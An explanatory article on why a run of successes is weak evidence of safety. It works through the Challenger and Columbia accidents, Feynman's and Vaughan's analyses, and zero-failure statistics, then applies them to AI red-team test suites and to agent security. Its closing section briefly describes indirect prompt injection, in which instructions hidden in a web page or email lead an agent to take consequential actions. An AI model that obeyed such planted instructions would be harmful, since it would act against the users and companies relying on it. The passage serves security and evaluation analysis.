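# Past survival read as evidence of safety in repeated risky operations

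## What did Feynman say was wrong with the O-ring reasoning?

People who repeat a dangerous operation, such as launching a rocket, tend to treat the attempts they have survived as evidence that the next one will be safe. Often they are right, as when millions of uneventful flights give us good reason to board an airliner. In other cases past attempts show very little, and the people who relied on them find this out only after an accident. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, and it took the safe return of those flights as grounds for flying again. The physicist Richard Feynman made the best-known criticism of that reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the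 report of the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The question now also applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps and can learn from the results of earlier runs.

A *clean record* is a series of attempts in which the failure of interest has not yet occurred. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had a clean record of 24 flights with no vehicle lost. A *near miss* is an attempt that could well have ended in failure but did not, partly by chance. A *warning sign* is damage or behaviour, short of failure, that the designers did not expect. A clean record can include any number of near misses and warning signs, because neither counts as the failure.

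### The joint and the launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Thiokol made the boosters in segments so that they could go to Florida by rail, and the joints between segments had to hold in very hot gas at high pressure. *The Challenger Accident* (Dunar and Waring, 1999), a chapter of NASA's history of the Marshall center, describes the joint design. A tongue on the rim of the upper segment fitted into a groove on the rim of the lower one. A rubber ring about a quarter of an inch thick, the primary O-ring, sealed the gap between them, and a second O-ring sat behind it as a backup. Putty on the inner side was meant to keep the hot gas off the rubber.

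The designers expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint tighter. In 1977 engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the firing pressure and found that the tongue and the inner wall of the groove bent apart instead. Feynman (1988), in *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry*, explains that the joint was about three times as thick as the casing wall, so the wall bowed outward under pressure and pulled the joint open. The rubber then had to spring out and fill a widening gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is too stiff to do this well, as Feynman showed at a public hearing by squeezing a piece of O-ring in a clamp and dipping it in ice water.

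Crews who took apart recovered boosters found two kinds of damage: erosion, where a jet of hot gas had burned away part of a ring, and blow-by, where gas had slipped past a ring before it sealed and left soot behind. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in its 1986 report that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Erosion first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. As it recurred, both organisations raised the amount of damage they called acceptable.

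The decision to fly went through the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that started with the contractor and ended at NASA headquarters about two weeks before launch. At each level, officials reviewed problems from the previous flight and decided whether the hardware was fit for the next one. In early 1984, after a flight with eroded rings, Marshall's review board let the next flight go ahead based on a short calculation, which Dunar and Waring reproduce: the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inch, and a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had still sealed in the laboratory.

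The damage got worse in 1985. A January launch, with the O-rings at 53°F, was the coldest so far. It produced blow-by in several joints and, for the first time, heat damage to a backup ring in a joint between case segments. In April the primary ring in one of the nozzle joints never sealed, and the backup behind it eroded. Marshall responded with a formal launch constraint, which blocked flights until someone had fixed the problem or shown it to be safe. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived the constraint for each later flight, including Challenger's last.

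On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for launch time was 29°F. Thiokol's engineers advised Marshall by telephone not to launch below 53°F. Marshall's managers disputed the evidence, pointing out that blow-by had also occurred at 75°F, and Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour to reconsider. When they returned, they recommended launching. They said the primary ring could withstand three times the erosion of the January 1985 flight, and that there was a backup ring behind it. Mulloy later explained that NASA was taking "essentially the same risk" as on every flight since it first saw erosion.

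The temperature on the pad was 36°F that morning, according to Teitel, writing for History.com. Feynman gives the launch temperature as 29°F, but that was the forecast. The launch was far colder than any before it on either figure. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 and broke up 73 seconds later. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to the seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster.

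### Feynman's argument

Feynman sat on the commission and wrote his paper separately from its main report. Goodwin (1986) recounts in *Challenger calamity* that several members objected to the paper's strong tone, and that the commission printed it as Appendix F.

In the review documents, Feynman repeatedly found the argument that because an earlier flight had taken a risk and returned safely, the next flight could take it too. He put this more bluntly in his 1988 account, writing that if the seals leaked a little and the flight succeeded, NASA concluded that the leak was not serious. Each acceptance made the next one easier because reviewers had one more success to cite, and the criteria for flying gradually became less strict without anyone deciding to relax them.

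Feynman objected that nobody knew what made the rings erode. Damage appeared on some flights and in some joints but not others, and its depth varied. An unidentified cause that has so far produced shallow damage may produce deep damage under other conditions. In his view, engineers could treat the earlier successful flights as evidence that the next one would be safe only if they completely understood the danger, and they did not.

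He also thought that officials had misread the damage. When a booster came back with a burnt ring, the joint had held, but the ring had burned where the design allowed no burning. Officials gave more weight to the joint having held, while Feynman gave more to the burning because it proved that the engineers had misunderstood how the joint worked. They therefore had no basis for predicting how severe the erosion would be on the next flight. In this report's terms, the erosion was a warning sign, but NASA had treated it as evidence of strength.

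The clearest instance is the "safety factor of three" that officials claimed after the January 1985 flight. Gas had eaten one-third of the way to the centre of a ring, and experiments had shown that a ring failed only when it was cut all the way to the centre. The officials' factor of three was the ratio of the damage needed for failure to the damage observed.

Feynman argued that the O-ring figure was not a true safety factor, and he used a bridge to explain why. An engineer may choose beams that can carry three times the expected load, to allow for unforeseen loads and undetected flaws in the material. If the expected load then cracks a beam one-third of the way through, the bridge may still stand, but it does not have a safety factor of three. Its design has failed, because the beam should not have cracked at all. A true safety factor compares the load that breaks a structure with the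 load the designer expected. The O-ring figure compared the damage that breaks a ring with the damage that had occurred, when the expected damage was zero. To rely on that figure, officials needed some reason to believe that the next flight would not erode a ring three times as deeply as the last, and they had none.

The modellers did have a formula for the erosion, but Feynman said there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". The first part used reasonable physics to calculate the heat at the point where a stream of hot gas hits the ring and comes to rest. The second part was a guess from data on a similar material. Those data suggested a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales, so the modellers assumed that the depth of erosion varied as the heat to the power 0.58, which means that doubling the heat deepens the erosion by about half. They then adjusted other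 constants until the result agreed with the erosion already seen.

Feynman gave specific reasons for not believing the erosion prediction. The data points were scattered around the fitted line, some at twice its height and some at half, so actual erosion of twice the prediction would have been unremarkable. That scatter alone reduces a safety margin of three to one and a half. The strength of the gas stream also depended on holes in the putty, which no one could predict. And blow-by showed that a ring could fail to seal even when the gas had eroded it only partly or not at all, so the depth of erosion did not measure the whole danger. Dunar and Waring find a related fault in ORING, the computer model Thiokol used to assess erosion risk. Thiokol built it on data from flights and tests, none of which had ended in catastrophe, so it gave no sign that a catastrophe was likely.

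In his most quoted line, Feynman compares this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a first shot that goes off harmlessly is "little comfort for the next". The comparison is imperfect because a roulette player knows how many chambers the gun has, so he learns nothing about the odds from surviving a shot. Nobody knew the shuttle's odds, so each safe return did provide a little information about them, though far too little to support the 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster that NASA's managers quoted.

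### The cracked turbine blades

Feynman wanted to know whether the boosters were a special case, so he looked at the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. He found that the rules for the turbine blades of a high-pressure fuel pump had been loosened in the same way.

NASA began with a rule it seems to have taken from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator of civil aircraft. Engineers could approve an engine for a given running time if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failing. The regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure, which added a further margin because a cracked blade can run for some time before it breaks.

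Cracks then turned up in many of the pump's blades, the earliest after 1,375 seconds at full power or its equivalent. The new rule limited the blades to that time. Anyone who complained that the factor of two had disappeared was told that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and that because half of that is 1,900, the limit of 1,375 was cautious.

Feynman objected that the turbine with no cracks was a single favourable case, and that two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. He argued that when some samples fail early, the factor of two should apply to the short-lived ones, which would have meant a limit of under 700 seconds. The crack recorded at 1,375 seconds was only found then. The last inspection to find none was at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have formed at any point in between, and later experiments did produce cracks at 1,150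 seconds. Challenger was due to finish its flight with an engine very close to the limit.

In the last step of the slide, officials proposed to count a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, and to leave cracks to maintenance crews. By that definition no engine had ever failed. The clean record came partly from the choice of what to count, so anyone shown such a record needs to ask what its keepers have left out. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, none of which had broken, and Feynman did not claim that the new definition was certainly unsafe. But he saw no evidence that cracks always grow that slowly.

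Feynman contrasted the O-ring reasoning with how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each release as though it were a hostile customer, and errors found at that stage caused alarm even though they had not affected any flight. He found no decline in standards there, but noted that managers had recently suggested cutting the tests, citing the good record.

### Vaughan's account

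The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade studying the same events and came to a different view of the people involved. As Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster*, her research drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She had expected to find misconduct, but when she examined the three most controversial rule violations the commission had alleged, she found that officials had followed NASA's rules in each case.

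Much of what shocked outsiders was routine inside the agency. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the engineering charts for the boosters. Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. They were there because NASA had decided before the first flight that some risk would always remain, and that engineers must judge whether to accept it and record their judgment. The waivers that angered the commission were signed documents issued after an extra review. The engineers who opposed the launch in January 1986 had themselves drawn up the earlier charts that listed the erosion as acceptable.

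Vaughan calls the process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people in an organisation follow the rules yet gradually come to treat a departure from what the design predicted as normal. She found the same sequence in launch after launch in the booster records. Engineers found damage and took it as a signal of possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. A successful flight then turned the decision into a precedent. The signals were also mixed, since several flights with no damage might follow one with a damaged ring.

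On this account, nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineers had static firings of the whole motor, bench tests of damaged rings, and a backup seal. Dunar and Waring largely agree, and add that most engineers at both Marshall and Thiokol sincerely believed the backup would work except in freak conditions. If the primary ring failed to seat, they expected the gas to reach the second ring almost at once and seal it before the joint had opened far.

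Vaughan's reply is convincing about motive, but it does less to weaken Feynman's criticism of the inference. Feynman had written that officials "fooled themselves", which does not describe people who knew they were gambling. Vaughan herself writes that the engineers were persuaded it was safe to fly by their analysis of the damage and by the success of the missions that followed. Feynman objected to treating that success as evidence of safety.

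The analysis was uneven. The bench tests gave evidence, independent of the flight record, about how much damage a ring could survive. They could not show how much damage the next flight would do, so the engineers estimated that from past flights and a fitted formula. The case for the backup ring was even weaker. Marshall had officially stopped counting it as a dependable backup in December 1982, after tests showed that it could stop working when the joint opened. In the summer of 1985 Thiokol measured how fast a backup ring recovers when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

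Mulloy later came to a view close to Feynman's. In a 1988 interview that Dunar and Waring cite, he said that if there was a fatal error, it was the decision to keep flying after April 1985, when a primary ring had been destroyed and its backup damaged. He said something was drastically wrong when a part that should suffer no damage suffered that much and people concluded that it was all right.

Vaughan adds an explanation of how careful people can make this mistake without being reckless or breaking rules. If reviewers ask each time whether the new damage falls within past experience, they will keep approving flights as that experience widens, and their paperwork will be in order throughout.

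### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come loose from the same part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights for which images existed, although the design did not allow for this. NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter because they usually meant only that some tiles had to be replaced, and it called familiar anomalies like these "in-family".

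In October 2002, two flights before the Columbia accident, a large piece of foam hit and damaged one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower status than earlier foam losses because they reasoned that the damage had led to nothing serious. They postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. No one had tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board borrowed Vaughan's phrase for its account of the two accidents, and it too rejected the roulette comparison as hindsight, arguing that a roulette player knows he may be about to die. Yet it described the error much as Feynman did, saying that anomalies that had not caused a catastrophe became engineering data in favour of flying again. The Board also noted that worried engineers had written increasingly urgent memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but that investigators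 looked for similar memos about the foam and found none.

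## How much does a run of successes show about the chance of failure?

Each safe return before the Challenger disaster was some evidence about the shuttle's risk, and a calculation shows how much. It assumes *stable conditions*, meaning that every attempt, past or future, has the same *failure rate* p (the chance that a single attempt ends in the failure of interest) and that no attempt affects another. Real operations often break this assumption, and a clean record is then usually weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

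An attempt with failure rate p succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a vehicle that fails once in 10 flights, the chance of 24 safe flights is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. For one that fails once in 100 flights, it is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%.

### The rule of three

Although p is unknown, we can work out which values of p would make a clean record surprising. Statisticians usually count a record as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 24 flights the bound is 11.7%. A vehicle with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of matching the shuttle's record.

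The *rule of three* is a shortcut to nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation reduces to np = 3. After n independent attempts without failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. For the shuttle this gives 12.5%, slightly above the exact figure, and the gap shrinks as n grows.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They thought it premature, even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice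 based on one such series.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in the bound means that if the failure rate were above it, a clean record this long would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the first attempt. A high bound also does not show that an operation is dangerous, since any operation, however safe, has a bound of about 26% after ten successes in a row.

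### Laplace's rule of succession

An upper bound is close to a worst case, and someone deciding whether to fly may want a single estimate instead. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives one. It treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first attempt. After n successes, it weights each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of the record if that value were true, and takes the average. That average is the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), divided by the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). The result is 1/(n + 2), which for the shuttle is 1 in 26, or about 3.8%.

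The same starting assumption gives the chance that the next m attempts all succeed, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 24 safe flights, there is an even chance of 25 more. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive a similar result for a computer program that runs continuously. If the program has run for some period without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion about it, it has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again.

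Laplace's assumption is strange for a spacecraft, because it gives half the probability to failure rates above 50%. Statisticians have other standard ways of representing ignorance, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that these give very different estimates when the data include no failures. One common alternative, which puts more of the starting probability near 0 and near 1, gives an estimated failure rate of 2% for the shuttle, about half of Laplace's figure. More extreme versions can bring the estimate as close to zero as one likes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback conclude that an assessor should work from what is known about the operation instead of pretending to know nothing.

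### The rival estimates of shuttle risk

NASA management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if management were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

A record supports whichever estimate gave it the higher chance, and the ratio of the two chances measures how strongly. Twenty-four safe flights in a row had a 99.98% chance if management's estimate was right and a 79% chance if the engineers' was. The ratio is 1.27, so the record favoured management's estimate, but only slightly. Someone who had found the two estimates equally plausible before the first flight should have given management's a probability of 56% after the twenty-fourth.

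| Failure rate per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Safe flights in a row needed before the chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 29 |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 74 |
| 1 in 50 | 62% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 300,000 |

It would have taken about 230 safe flights in a row to favour management's estimate of the risk, 1 in 100,000 per flight, by ten to one over an estimate of 1 in 100. A single loss is 1,000 times more likely at the higher risk, so the loss of Challenger far outweighed the evidence from the previous 24 flights.

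Estimates for the shuttle's main engines were just as far apart. Feynman collected figures of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall, 1 in 100,000 from NASA management and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. For the engines, he had a record of failures to work with. There had been about 16 serious ones in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, with 13 in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess amounts to at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions, not counting known faults that engineers had not yet fixed.

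### The reference class

Since 24 successful flights were barely enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, a sensible estimate had to rest mainly on other evidence, such as the record of other rockets. Those rockets could serve as a *reference class*, a set of similar cases whose failure rate is used as a starting estimate.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, because Ullian's count included the first flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding mistakes. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, a rate below 1 in 100 might be possible, but probably not 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, so the risk per flight was double the risk per rocket.

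NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that they defended their view with the history of crewed flight just after refusing to estimate reliability from history.

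According to *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), NASA required its early risk analysts to use the opinions of its own experts as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis of the system.

The chance of failure inferred from a run of successes can depend heavily on the starting estimate. Suppose the starting estimate is a booster failure rate of 1 in 100, or 1 in 50 per shuttle flight, with the weight of 50 imaginary flights and one failure. Adding 24 real flights without failure changes the estimate to 1 in 74. If the starting estimate is instead management's figure of 1 in 100,000, with the weight of 100,000 imaginary flights and one failure, the same 24 flights change it to 1 in 100,024. Both calculations use the record correctly, but their answers differ by a factor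 of more than 1,000.

The next question is therefore whether the reference class is a good one. Littlewood and Strigini note that it can mislead either because the sample doesn't represent the class or because the new case doesn't belong to it. The shuttle's boosters did differ from earlier rockets, and NASA took more care over them, which is a reason to lower the estimated chance of failure somewhat. But to lower it by a factor of several thousand, NASA needed evidence that the extra care worked that well, and a couple of dozen flights could not provide it.

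The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the true rate had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing two or more would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. A booster caused only one of the losses, Challenger's. One booster loss in 135 flights is a lower rate than the 1 in 50 used above, but boosters that failed at 1 in 50 would still have had about a 25% chance of causing no more than one loss. The record settles the dispute between managers and engineers, but 135 flights are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 100.

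Formal studies made after Challenger gave similar estimates. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report a median estimate of 1 in 78 from a study for the Galileo mission, which carried plutonium, and a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 from a fuller study in 1995. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA used 30 years of experience, towards the end of the programme, to re-estimate the risk of the early flights. According to collectSPACE, NASA put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. If those figures are right, even the engineers were too optimistic, and the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely.

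### Known and unknown failure rates

A Russian roulette player with one bullet in six chambers who spins the cylinder before every shot knows from the start that each shot carries a 1 in 6 risk, and surviving ten shots doesn't change that risk.

Now suppose he picks one of two revolvers at random, one holding a single bullet and the other empty, without knowing which he has. The first shot carries a risk of 1 in 12. If he survives ten shots, spinning each time, the probability that he is holding the loaded gun falls from 50% to 14%, and the risk of the next shot falls to about 2.3%. The loaded gun is as dangerous as before, but his survival is evidence that he has the empty one. Most real operations, including the shuttle, resemble this second game.

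Past survival does provide some evidence of safety. A thousand launches in a row without a loss would be very strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, because a vehicle with that failure rate would have less than one chance in 20,000 of such a record. The next launch might still fail, but pointing this out does not show how likely failure is. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives a more modest example, in which a hospital moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and none comes to harm. That result indicates a low risk, but by the rule of three it is still consistent with a risk of up to 3%.

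Overstating a failure rate to be careful can also do damage. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The test's false-alarm rate was unknown. The rule of three gave a cautiously high estimate of it, which understated the chance that the baby was ill. That chance was about 2% using the rule of three, compared with about 5% using their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, 1 in 14,000.

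Paté-Cornell and Dillon recount that in the 1960s, analysts working on NASA's Apollo moon missions used deliberately pessimistic failure rates for the parts. The calculated chance of success was so small that NASA turned away from numerical risk analysis. A few years later, people at the agency were casually quoting failure rates of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

### Why trials alone cannot show very low rates

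The rule of three also implies that supporting a claimed failure rate of p requires about 3/p attempts without a failure. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights.

Some industries demand much lower failure rates. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini defend this as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. It is hard to know whether a system meets the requirement.

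Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Engineers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time. To distinguish the system reliably from one ten times worse, they would need to see three failures, which would take 342 years even with all 10,000 copies. The exception is a program that runs rarely in use but quickly in a test. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are equivalent to 1.14 million years of use. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

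Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Zhao and colleagues take one fatal accident in 10 billion miles as a plausible eventual target. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident to support a claim that its cars meet that target. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

An assessor with a strong prior belief can reach high confidence after a short test, but most of that confidence comes from the belief and very little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an assessor who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test raised the figure only from 46%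 to 50%. The assessor therefore needs a good independent reason for the 46%, such as a sound design or a proof that part of the program is correct. Zhao and colleagues try to limit how much an assessor must assume by using conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the worst conclusion consistent with the few prior beliefs the assessor can defend.

Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority's output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, multiplying the rates shows that two versions will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But in an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would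 predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Engineers could measure the rate of joint failures directly, but if it were one in 10 million hours, this would take over 1,000 years of testing.

Under guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, Britain's nuclear regulator never let assessors assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers who needed a lower risk had to get it from other safety systems. By the rule of three, about 30,000 failure-free tests would support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

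### Clean results on AI test suites

The same arithmetic applies to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines these tests. Each prompt counts as an attempt and each harmful answer as a failure. AdvBench, a public test suite, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model at that bound would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million similar prompts.

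Another suite, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would complete it without a failure 73% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. For a model that answers harmfully once in 100,000 prompts, the same threshold would require about 300,000 prompts.

Kaur accepts that such tests can have value. If the question is whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, about as weakly as 24 safe flights favoured the NASA managers' view.

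Kaur also finds, correctly, that at the 1% rate a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful answer. This is easy to misunderstand because both results favour the lower rate, since a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. For rarer harms, a single failure favours the higher rate instead, and when that rate is below about 1 in 750, it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

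These figures treat every prompt as an independent trial, but test suites often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family, the number of independent trials is only about 29% of the number of prompts. The 520 prompts then count as roughly 150 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 2%.

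Testers can get stronger evidence by using a better attack as well as by running more prompts. A skilled attacker who adapts each attempt to the last answer has run only one trial, however many messages it took, but that trial can provide strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, such an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000. To find out whether an attack is that good, testers have to try it on a model they know to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports how often its attacks succeed against such models. Testers also need to know how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models, because if it works 90%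 of the time on those too, its failure is no evidence of safety.

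## When does a clean record stop applying to the next attempt?

The calculations so far assumed stable conditions. If conditions change, even a long, accurate record can be a poor guide to the next attempt. In some operations, past successes make the next attempt more dangerous.

### Hazards that grow with use

If a Russian roulette player spins the cylinder only once, at the start, every empty chamber he passes leaves fewer places for the bullet. The risk is 1/6 on the first shot, then 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and after five harmless shots the sixth is certain to kill him. An observer who knew only about the five harmless shots, and applied Laplace's rule, would put the risk of the sixth at 1 in 7.

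The same can happen even when survival is some evidence of safety, as with the earlier player who picks at random between a loaded revolver and an empty one.

| Harmless shots so far | Risk of the next shot if he spins every time | Risk of the next shot if he spins only once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 14.3% |

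Either way, each harmless shot makes it more likely that he has the empty gun. If he spins only once, five harmless shots cut the probability that the gun is loaded from 50% to 14%. But the risk of the next shot still rises, because if the gun is loaded, the bullet must be in the next chamber.

Parts that wear out become more likely to fail with use, just as the risk in Russian roulette rises with each pull if nobody spins the cylinder again. If fifty new turbine blades each run for 500 seconds without cracking, they total 25,000 seconds of clean running but give no direct evidence about a blade's 501st second. To judge the next flight, an engineer needs to know how many blades have already lasted as long as that flight's blades will have run by its end. Feynman objected to the shuttle's blade rules on similar grounds.

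Hazards can also fall with use. Feynman allowed for this when he adjusted Ullian's count for the first flights of new rockets. If a new design gets through its early flights without a failure, and engineers fix the faults they find, later flights should be safer than the formulas suggest.

### Success changes the operators

People respond to success in ways that can change the failure rate. In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) made this central to their explanation of the accident. In their account, a run of successes changes what decision-makers believe about the chance of succeeding again. People also get used to things, so something that is alarming the first time is familiar by the fifth.

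Engineers are responsible mainly for whether the machine works safely and managers for its cost and schedule, and their goals partly conflict. After enough successes, a margin that nobody has needed yet starts to look like waste. The organisation trims it, the next attempt succeeds, and people cite that success as a reason to trim something else. Starbuck and Milliken call this *fine-tuning*. It lowers the chance of success, and they say it continues until there is a serious failure.

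Vaughan's normalization of deviance explains how reviewers come to accept unexpected damage. In fine-tuning, the operation itself also changes, so the attempts in the record differ from the one under review. The suggestion to cut the shuttle's software tests was a nearly pure example of fine-tuning, because those tests had helped produce the good record that managers cited.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading a record can become in this way. Suppose an operation starts with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and its managers remove a check or margin after every ten successes, raising the rate by half each time. The operation has a 61% chance of completing its first 80 attempts without a failure. By then its failure rate is 1 in 39, about four times the average over those 80 attempts and twice the 1 in 82 that Laplace's rule would give. The chance of at least one failure passes 50% by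 the 88th attempt, whereas it would have taken until the 693rd if the managers had changed nothing.

The theory is hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that an operation that has not yet failed is still moving toward failure. Practice can also make a crew better, which lowers the failure rate. Some reduction in safety margins is sensible too, since margins cost money and a long clean record is a fair reason to relax a design that was far too cautious. But it is a mistake to count the whole of the old record as evidence that the operation is safe with smaller margins.

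Security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a related argument about AI agents, using Vaughan's phrase. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the core of it. Companies increasingly let a language model's output trigger consequential actions, although the model does not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker interferes. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and according to Rehberger companies gradually lower their guard or skip human review because "it worked last time". He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

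Rehberger argues from examples and doesn't measure the effect. To measure it, someone would have to record how often companies drop checks after a clean run, then compare their later failures with those of companies that kept the checks. The mechanism is plausible, but the essay doesn't show how common it is or how much risk it adds.

A clean record is also less reliable when failures come from attackers rather than worn rubber, because attackers choose their targets. They have little reason to attack an agent that can only summarise documents and a good reason to attack one that can make payments, so the failure rate may rise just when the company decides that the agent has earned more access. If a year passes without a successful attack, it may be because nobody skilled made a serious attempt. Prompt injection had not yet caused a headline-grabbing economic loss when Willison wrote in December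 2025, and he wondered whether anyone would care about the problem until it did.

### The next attempt lies outside past conditions

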